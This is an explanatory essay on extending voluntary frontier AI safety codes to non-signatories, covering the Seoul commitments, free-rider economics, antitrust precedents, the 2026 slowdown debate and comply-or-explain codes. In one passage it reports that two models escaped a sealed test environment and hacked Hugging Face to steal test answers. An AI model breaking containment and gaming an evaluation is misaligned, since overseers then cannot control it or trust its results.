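# How Law Extends Industry Safety Codes to Companies That Did Not Sign Them

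## Why a voluntary code binds only its signatories

An industry code is a set of conduct rules that the companies in a field write, wholly or partly, for themselves. Stockbrokers, advertisers and chemical makers have had such codes for decades, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have written them since 2023. The frontier developers' codes deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

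A voluntary code binds only the companies that agree to it. Non-signatories in the same industry owe nothing under it, however risky their products are and however many of their competitors have signed. Governments have several legal ways to extend such codes to non-signatories, and they have used most of them in older industries such as finance and electricity.

### Contract, code and law

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce between the parties who made it. Suppose five developers sign a contract to test every new model for thirty days before release, and one of them releases a model after ten. The other four can sue, but they cannot enforce the contract against a sixth developer that did not sign it, even if it runs no tests. Lawyers in the English tradition use the term privity of contract for the general rule that the parties to an agreement cannot put a duty on someone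 outside it, which prevents a group of companies from imposing obligations on its rivals.

A voluntary code has no force of its own. A trade association can make the code a condition of membership, which binds members by contract, and the association may fine or expel a member that breaks it. A company can also announce that it will follow the code. If it then breaks the code, its reputation suffers somewhat, and in the United States a regulator may treat a false public claim as a deceptive practice. The offence is the deception, so a company that never claimed to follow the code has not committed it.

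A statute binds every company that fits its description, whether or not the company agreed to it, and the legislature can attach fines or other sanctions. However, legislators must agree on the text and on any later changes to it.

Most of what AI companies have promised about safety takes the form of an announcement, usually at a government's invitation.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others came from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral), South Korea (Naver and Samsung), the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and China (Zhipu). MLex (2025) reported that four more joined in February 2025: the chipmaker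 Nvidia, the coding startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains eight numbered commitments. A signatory promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. It also promises to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and state in advance what it will do if a model crosses one. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the signatory undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining commitments cover investment in better risk assessment, internal responsibility, public reporting, and outside scrutiny. Each company also promised to publish a frontier AI framework, a written protocol for assessing and reducing severe risks, by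 the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

Each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. The code is explicitly voluntary and has no complaints procedure, inspections or penalties.

Publishing a framework is the promise that an outsider can check most easily. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance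 practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety. More than a year after the deadline, the visible consequence for such companies has been to appear on lists like these.

The existing frameworks vary a good deal. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, although the Seoul text commits every signatory to both in the extreme case. Cohere's framework had neither. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers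 allow may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the wording is often too vague to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. Earlier pledges have a similar record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one study found that companies did best on content provenance, such as watermarking AI output, and worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

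DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's leading developers, have published no framework, but this does not breach the Seoul commitments because neither company signed them.

### What became of the promises by late 2026

Some of the most diligent signatories have since loosened their own rules. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or voided a pledge to pause unilaterally as a model approached a red line, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's case is the best documented. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and version 3.4 in 2026. The Future of Life Institute criticises version 3.0, from February 2026, for walking back the pause commitment. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to make the change,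 and explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas (2026), *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

Meanwhile, the number of pledges has grown. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though its text leaves open the possibility that legislators will codify the measures later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating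 ambition*, reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "self-policing". According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, people from Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it.

In early December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and board committees. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The same article covers the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III and which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed. Their legal status is also unclear.

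Between those two came the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, signed by ten companies and six countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies and notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China are missing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on both the White House and Paris lists, and no Chinese company appears on either. Whatever duties a company has under these codes therefore depend on which invitations it accepted, and a developer that accepted none has no duties under them.

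### Why staying out can pay

In economics, a free rider is someone who benefits from a common effort without contributing to it. A safety code can create free riders even when every company wants it to succeed.

In a simple example, five developers are each considering the same safety step, such as a long round of testing before release. The step costs its adopter 10. According to Thomas, a company that invests more in safety will release later, lose customers, and possibly lose the investors who would have paid for its next model. The step also makes a disaster less likely, and since a disaster at one developer would hurt the others too, every developer gains 4 each time any one of them adopts. If *n* developers adopt, each adopter's net gain is 4*n* − 10, and each non-adopter's is 4*n*.

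| Developers that adopt | Result for each adopter | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | – |

A developer that adopts the code alone loses 6. If all five adopt it, each gains 10, so a complete code is far better for everyone than no code. But if four have adopted, the fifth gets 16 by staying out, while the adopters get 6 each. If it joins, it gets only 10. At every row of the table, joining leaves a developer 6 worse off, because adopting costs it 10 and returns only 4 to it. The fifth developer's joining would give the other four 16 in total, but it would receive none of that gain.

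The four adopters are also tempted to drop out, because each would raise its payoff from 6 to 12 if the others kept following the code.

A company does better to adopt the code if the expected penalty for not adopting it is above 6. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it, so if a regulator catches one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 24. A reward worth more than 6 that only adopters can receive, such as protection from certain lawsuits, has the same effect.

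The four adopters can agree by contract to penalize each other for violations, which may be enough to hold them to the code, but such a contract does not bind the fifth company, which has agreed to nothing. The four could threaten to drop the safety step unless the fifth joins. If the fifth believed them, it would join, because its choice would be between 10 and 0. But the threat is hard to believe, because the four still gain 6 each by going ahead without the fifth. Such a threat also gives any one company the power to block the code. Leading developers have nonetheless made a similar conditional offer on the larger question of pausing frontier development. In mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all voiced support for the option of a pause, but none offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute observes that each call depended on several companies, in the United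 States, China and other countries, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms.

The figures are invented. Real developers differ in size and in how much they fear a disaster, and nobody can reliably measure the benefit of a safety test. A company would take the step even without a code if its own gain exceeded the cost.

### The legal routes

The state can supply the missing penalty or reward in several ways. The lightest is a comply-or-explain rule, which requires a company to follow a code or publicly explain why it doesn't. Companies listed in London are subject to such a rule under the UK's corporate governance code. A safe harbour gives companies that follow a recognised code a legal advantage, such as protection from liability. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but a developer that signs can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the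 EU's AI Act.

An extension order is a government act that makes an agreement between some companies binding on every company in its field. Several European countries use such orders for wage agreements. Statutory backing gives legal force to an existing private code, or to the body that issues it, and leaves both in place. Parliament did this for the Takeover Panel, which polices company takeovers in the UK. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government supervisor, and membership can be compulsory. Thomas gives the example of FINRA, which every American brokerage firm must join and which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A legislature can also impose duties on companies directly, as California did with SB 53, which requires every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply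 with it.

| Route | Who writes the rules | Whom they bind | What follows a breach | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment (Seoul) | Companies and host governments; each company writes its own framework | Signatories | Bad publicity | Each company, for its own framework |
| Comply-or-explain code | Usually a regulator or expert committee, after consulting industry | Every company in the class that the law names, but only to comply or explain | Nothing if the company explains; a regulator's sanction if it does not | The body that issues the code |
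| Safe harbour | A standards body, an industry group or a regulator | Nobody; following the code is optional | Loss of the legal advantage | The code's issuer; the legislature, for the advantage |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with developers and others taking part | Signatories; the AI Act binds all providers on the EU market | Possible fines under the Act; a non-signatory must show compliance by other means | The EU's AI Office oversees revision of the code; EU legislators amend the Act |
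| Extension order | The parties to the original agreement | Every company in the field that the order covers | The same sanctions as for the original parties | The parties, followed by a new order |
| Statutory backing (Takeover Panel) | The private body | Everyone taking part in a takeover within its remit | Rulings and public censure; court orders if needed | The private body, within limits that the statute sets |
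| Compulsory membership (FINRA) | The private body, subject to SEC approval | Every firm that wants to trade as a broker-dealer | Fines, restitution, suspension or a permanent bar | The private body proposes; the SEC approves or reverses |
| Direct statutory duty (SB 53) | The legislature writes the duty; each developer writes its framework | Every large frontier developer | A civil penalty, if the state's attorney general sues | The legislature, for the duty; each developer, for its framework |

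## Does cooperation between developers need the state? The argument and the objections

Developers that want the whole industry to follow a safety code can try to bring the others in themselves, or they can ask the state to do it. The argument for asking the state has four premises:

1. One capable developer outside a safety agreement can undo much of what the agreement achieves.
2. The signatories cannot force that developer to comply, either because they lack the means or because the law forbids them to use it.
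3. Legislation can force it.
4. The benefit of doing so is greater than the cost.

All four have to hold. Someone who rejects one of them can value safety codes and still oppose giving them legal force.

### How much one outsider can undo

Whether cooperation between developers needs the state depends on the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model with disastrous results, that a safety step would cut this to 0.5%, and that one developer's accident does not make another's more likely. If nobody takes the step, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 9.6%. It falls to 2.5% if all five take it, and to 3.9% if only four do. The four signatories therefore get about four fifths of the possible reduction without the fifth company's help. The fifth company still poses its original 2% risk, but its refusal does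 not reduce the benefit of the others' precautions.

The best-known accident of 2026 was of this kind. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Better isolation at OpenAI would have prevented the break-in regardless of what other developers did.

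Misuse is different because if four developers' models refuse to help with a cyberattack, the attacker can turn to a fifth. If the fifth model is equally capable and has no safeguards, the other four companies' efforts protect the public very little. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer used the term "weakest-link" for goods like this, where everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful party provides. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case because users can remove the safeguards.

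The outsider must have a capable model, since a weak one gives an attacker little help. But the number of capable outsiders will probably grow. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects models from around the world to approach the level of today's best and become broadly available. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also describes a limited period in which the best models can help defenders repair critical systems before attackers have anything similar. On that view, even an agreement that doesn't cover every developer is useful because it gives defenders more time.

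An agreement to slow down is more fragile than an agreement on testing. If a company outside the agreement is six months behind, the signatories can slow down for about that long before it overtakes them. After that, they have lost their lead and gained little safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this fear among American developers and policymakers, who worry mainly about China. An outsider can also weaken the signatories' resolve without doing anything dangerous. Anthropic gave its competitors' speed as the reason for loosening its pause pledge in February 2026.

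### Private pressure on an outsider

The signatories cannot sue a company that never signed, but they may be able to put commercial pressure on it. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, and the big cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all signed the Seoul commitments. Any of them could use its contracts to require a customer that trains a model above a certain size to publish a frontier AI framework and let an outsider audit it. An insurer could charge a developer more, or refuse to cover it, until it followed the code. Large corporate customers could make following the code a condition of buying.

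This has worked elsewhere. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks set up a council to maintain a common standard for protecting card data. A shop that wants to accept cards has to follow the standard under its contract with its bank, and the bank can pass on fines to a shop that doesn't. Most shops had no part in writing the standard, but few can afford to refuse cards.

Frontier developers have more room to refuse the code. Google designs its own chips, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, and a company that can spend billions on training can go without insurance. A Chinese developer can look for chips and customers at home. Suppliers also have a free-rider problem. A cloud company that insists on the code may lose the customer to one that doesn't, so each would prefer to leave the insisting to others. They could all agree to turn the customer away, but American antitrust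 law makes that legally risky.

### The antitrust limits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A single company is mostly free to choose its customers, but competitors who agree on whom to refuse are taking part in a joint boycott. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they condemn them without hearing any justification. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

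*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) is the classic boycott case. The Guild's members designed and made women's dresses. To stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, which federal law did not protect, they refused to sell to any shop that also sold copies. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies and ran its own tribunals, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to stop. The Supreme Court upheld the order and agreed that the Commission could refuse to hear evidence about how much harm copying did. The justices objected that the Guild had made itself "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and courts. A group of AI developers and cloud companies that cut off a rival for ignoring their safety code would look rather similar.

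*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) left more room for collective action. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect the private telephone lines that linked them to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member. It gave Silver no warning, reason or hearing. The Court held that such an order would ordinarily be illegal *per se*, but accepted that the duty Congress gave exchanges in 1934 to regulate their members could excuse some collective action. It did not excuse this order, because the exchange had followed no fair procedure and the SEC had no power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange's members to fix commission rates because the SEC supervised those rates. Companies can therefore act together under a statute and a public supervisor in ways that would otherwise be illegal.

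A group that only writes a standard and lets customers decide whether it matters faces less antitrust risk, but *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) limits what such a group can do. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980, before its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to vote against it. They won by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The justices accepted that private standards can benefit consumers, provided that experts judge the products on their merits and the procedure keeps interested companies from skewing the result.

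The rules on boycotts have softened a little since 1963. In a 1985 case about a stationers' purchasing cooperative, the Court held that boycotts are automatically illegal mainly when the group has market power or controls something its rivals need. That would not help the leading AI developers and their cloud suppliers much, because they probably have both.

An agreement to slow down is riskier still, because it limits what competitors produce. The closest precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence, reasoning that Congress should decide whether competition in a field is dangerous.

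The cases support the claim that developers cannot lawfully act together against an outsider, at least in the United States. They give less support to the broader claim that private pressure never works. A dominant supplier acting alone may still have considerable leverage, although the law also restricts its choices if it is a monopolist.

### What legislation can reach

A statute, or an order issued under one, can bind a company without its consent. For example, Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and federal officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But Nolan writes that the officials acted with "few rules or transparency", so the power to bind a company does not guarantee that the company knows the rule in advance, or that the rule is good.

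National law also mainly reaches companies that operate or sell in a government's territory. A government can do very little about a foreign developer that posts its model's weights online and sells nothing locally. An American statute would cover American non-signatories, but it would reach foreign ones only as far as they want American customers. This is a serious gap if the non-signatory that signatories fear most is Chinese. Private agreements that Chinese developers have not joined have the same gap, so it is a stronger argument against relying on national law alone than for leaving the matter to companies.

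Legislatures are slow, too, and the text they pass may be out of date before it takes effect. This is one reason to let companies write the technical details and have the law require them to follow what they wrote.

### Who gains from a binding rule

In the example of five developers from the previous section, the last company pays 10 to adopt the safety step and the five together gain 20. Compelling it leaves the group 10 better off before the costs of compulsion, so the group benefits overall only if those costs are less than 10. They include the regulator's budget and the damage from bad rules. Two well-known arguments in economics give reasons to expect bad rules.

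George Stigler made one of these objections in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Companies have a lot at stake in how the state regulates their industry, while each voter has very little and pays little attention. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists call this capture. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

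Steven Salop and David Scheffman made the other in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A large company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a yearly audit costs every developer $50 million. A developer that sells a billion units of service pays 5 cents a unit, while a small rival that sells 50 million units pays $1. If the rival raises its prices to cover the audit, the large developer can raise its own by 20 cents without losing customers. It takes in an extra $200 million and is $150 million better off after paying for the audit. It doesn't have to drive the rival out of business or sell at a loss, as it would in a price war.

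Both worries apply to frontier AI. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that testing and auditing rules need dedicated teams, which a company with thousands of engineers can afford and a laboratory of forty people cannot. Chen gives no figures for the cost of compliance, and a laboratory that small is unlikely to be training a frontier model anyway. Lehane proposes that the law cover only the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier and leave startups and researchers alone. That would protect small companies, but it would do less for a medium-sized challenger that the law would soon cover. Evidence on how binding rules affect smaller firms comes mainly from wage agreements that governments have extended to whole industries.

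The usual reply to both objections is public supervision. A supervisor can reject a rule that serves only the incumbents, hold hearings where smaller companies can object, and hear appeals. I find the reply stronger against raised costs than against capture.

 

Differences in cost appear in company accounts, and a regulator can scale the duties to a company's size. Capture is harder to deal with, because Stigler's examples were themselves public supervisors. The risk of capture depends largely on who pays the supervisor and whether its staff understand the technology as well as the companies do. Having no supervisor would not solve the problem, though, because frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules, as Lehane concedes.

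### The slowdown debate of 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which they said the world lacks, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to Axios, they said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one laboratory from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. People inside the industry thus accepted most of the argument that cooperation needs the state, at least for slowing down.

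Five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois then asked for something close to the opposite. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which the companies would negotiate among themselves and third parties would be able to verify. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, linked the call to the Hugging Face attack and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The legislators doubted that governments could act in time, but they did not want the pact to replace legislation. Their statement contains no answer to the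 antitrust problem, and state legislators have no power to waive federal law.

Anthropic chief Amodei wrote in an essay on 12 September that government mediation would help, and that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation, which is different from claiming that the companies don't need an exemption. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

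On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI business that SpaceX acquired with xAI) in federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies breached section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. They cite no leaked documents and say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

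The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after the engineers' case they may not need to. Their harder task is to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, since executives can favour a slowdown and work together on safety methods without promising each other anything about pace. Competitors can also lawfully ask the government for rules together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI. Even an unsuccessful suit makes a private pact more expensive than a law that requires the same conduct.

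When the plaintiffs filed, Congress had enacted no exemption and no agency had ordered the companies to act together. Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to support prices, even if officials had known about it. Congress has provided one narrow route in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the attorney general has approved. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

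The White House accord of 29 September does not address the pace of AI development. Amodei signed it for Anthropic, alongside Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and leaders of Google, OpenAI and xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces parts of the text, in which the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each must monitor its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not hack other systems. Each of the accord's four layers of control covers a single company, so no company promises a competitor anything about speed. This probably makes the accord much safer under antitrust law than a pact on pace would be.

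The accord is also not legally binding. House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing beside Trump, described its contents as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump predicted that the companies would police each other, but the four layers give them no means of doing so. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

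The drafting history lends some support to the worry about capture. Stan says that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch, and that Huang gathered support for it. If Congress turned the accord into law without much scrutiny, rules first drafted by Meta's chief executive would bind Meta's competitors. But the text is a single page of general duties, and it is hard to see which rival it would shut out.

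The deadlines the companies accepted in early December are also loose. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company need only "aim" to hold its board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for a report. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign in September, have no deadlines.

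## Comply-or-explain codes

Under a comply-or-explain rule, Microsoft and Amazon would have had to follow the White House accord's measures or explain publicly why they did not. A company can satisfy such a rule without adopting any of the measures, as long as it publishes its reasons.

### What the law requires and what it leaves open

Comply-or-explain combines an optional code with compulsory disclosure. The code describes good practice, and a company may depart from any part of it. A statute or stock exchange listing rule requires every company of a certain kind to state whether it followed the code and explain any departures. A company that departs from the code meets this requirement by giving a reason, even a bad one, and breaches it only by saying nothing or saying something false.

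Suppose a code recommends outside testing of every new AI model before release, and a developer doesn't want to do it. If the code is purely voluntary, the developer can ignore it. Under a comply-or-explain rule, the developer can skip the test but must publish its reasons. Under a mandatory rule, it must arrange the test or face a penalty.

Some codes use a variant called "apply and explain", which suits broad principles better than specific steps. The company has to apply each principle, but it decides how and describes what it did. One principle might be that people who did not build a model should check it.

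### The British model

Investors had lost confidence in company accounts, so in May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees UK company reporting, set up a committee with the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession. Adrian Cadbury, a former chairman of the Cadbury chocolate company, led it. While the committee worked, regulators closed the fraudulent bank BCCI, and the public learned that the publisher Robert Maxwell had plundered his companies' pension funds.

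The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a short code for company boards. For example, no one person should have unchecked power over a company, and every listed company should have an audit committee of directors from outside its management. The London Stock Exchange agreed to require listed companies to state whether they followed the code and to give reasons where they did not. It could publicly censure a company that did not make this statement.

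The committee considered a statutory code but thought it would work less well, because a statute sets a minimum and boards might follow its letter but not its spirit. It warned, however, that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code, and added that any later regulation would be better directed if it enforced what companies had already shown to be workable.

The FRC now maintains the code. The current edition, *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), covers companies in the main listing categories wherever they are incorporated. Companies must apply its broad Principles and either comply with its more detailed Provisions or explain why they have not. These duties come from a listing rule of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial markets regulator. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024), a company's annual report must describe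 how it applied the Principles, in enough detail for shareholders to evaluate how it did so. It must also list any Provisions the company did not follow, for how long, and why. Auditors review some of these statements before publication, mainly those on audit and internal controls.

The FCA can act against a company that leaves the statement out, but neither the FCA nor the FRC decides whether a company's reason is good enough. Shrives and Brennan (2015) point out that no regulation governs what an explanation must contain. Shareholders judge the reason, and they can question the board, vote against directors or sell their shares.

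### Compliance, explanations and inattentive shareholders

*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) covers 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the code rose steadily, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations. An earlier version of the paper (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) has the detailed figures.

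The researchers checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions, such as limiting executives' notice periods to a year. Companies had complied in 84.7% of the 10,288 checks. Average compliance rose from 76.7% at the start of the period to 91.4% at the end, and compliance with the notice-period provision from 35% to 80%. The study had no comparison group of companies that the rule didn't cover, so other pressures may explain part of the rise. But compliance grew most on the two provisions that were new or much stricter in 1998, which suggests that the code made a difference.

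The explanations were much worse. In 17% of departures the company gave no explanation at all, which was a breach of the rule. The researchers sorted the rest by whether they contained verifiable facts specific to the company. The drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline passed this test in 2002 by linking its directors' two-year notice periods to the protection of its intellectual property. Reuters failed it in 1999, when it wrote only that it considered a senior independent director "unnecessary at present". Out of every hundred checks, roughly ninety showed compliance, two showed a departure with no explanation, six showed a departure with an unconvincing explanation, and two showed a departure with a genuine one. Even the last figure is generous, because the researchers did not ask whether the specific reasons made business sense.

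Shareholders seem to have given the explanations little attention. Companies tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until they switched to full compliance. Companies that complied or gave specific reasons also returned about 5% a year more than companies with vague or missing reasons, and the gap exceeded 12% among companies of similar size and valuation. If investors had been reading the explanations closely, they would have bid up the better companies' shares until the gap closed. The researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the true gap may be smaller.

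The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions with poor explanations or none, and shareholders apparently did not mind while profits were good. In July 2004, after buying its rival Safeway, it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more followed. Investors pressed for change only after that, and by September 2005 the company had gone from no outside directors to five. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, found a similar pattern among FTSE 100 companies (Britain's largest listed companies) that had departed from the code for years. Investors' tolerance appeared to depend on the share price, which is much easier to judge than the merits of an unusual board structure. MacNeil and Li concluded that people overstate the benefits of the code's flexibility and that Parliament could incorporate it into company law.

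Recent figures are harder to interpret. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that, in a sample of 100 companies, the number that reported departing from at least one provision fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025. The number rose to 39 in the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), but this was the first review under the new edition of the code. The FRC does not treat the rise as bad news, since it wants companies to use the code's flexibility, but it found the quality of explanations inconsistent.

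The FRC has also had to persuade investors that departures are acceptable. In March it told them, and the advisers who recommend how they should vote, that a well-reasoned departure is not a governance failure (FRC, 2026). *From principles to prosperity*, written by a fund-management veteran and former supporter of the system and published by the Institute of Directors, argues that the system cannot be fixed. It says that index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and cannot examine each one's reasons, so companies follow all 41 provisions to avoid trouble. It proposes replacing comply-or-explain with "apply and explain".

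The British record suggests that having to make a public statement moves companies towards a code, even without a penalty for refusing to follow it. But it also suggests that the pressure works mostly by making departures uncomfortable, and that shareholders are poor at telling good reasons for departing from bad ones.

### Nasdaq's board-diversity rule

The US stock exchange Nasdaq used the same device in a rule that the SEC approved in August 2021. Most companies listed on Nasdaq had to have at least two diverse directors, normally a woman and someone who identified as LGBTQ+ or as a member of an underrepresented minority, or explain why they did not. Nasdaq did not intend to judge the explanations. Companies also had to publish statistics on their boards' make-up.

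Two conservative groups challenged the SEC's approval. A three-judge panel upheld it in 2023, but in December 2024 the full Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck the rule down by nine votes to eight, in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*. An American exchange writes its own listing rules, but the SEC may approve them only if they serve the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The majority held that these purposes were mainly to protect investors from fraud, manipulation and speculation and to stop exchanges from abusing their position, and that board diversity was not adequately connected to them. It rejected the SEC's argument that disclosure was a purpose in its own right. The dissenting judges thought that the SEC had only a limited role in reviewing a private exchange's rule and had properly deferred to Nasdaq's judgement about what investors wanted to know.

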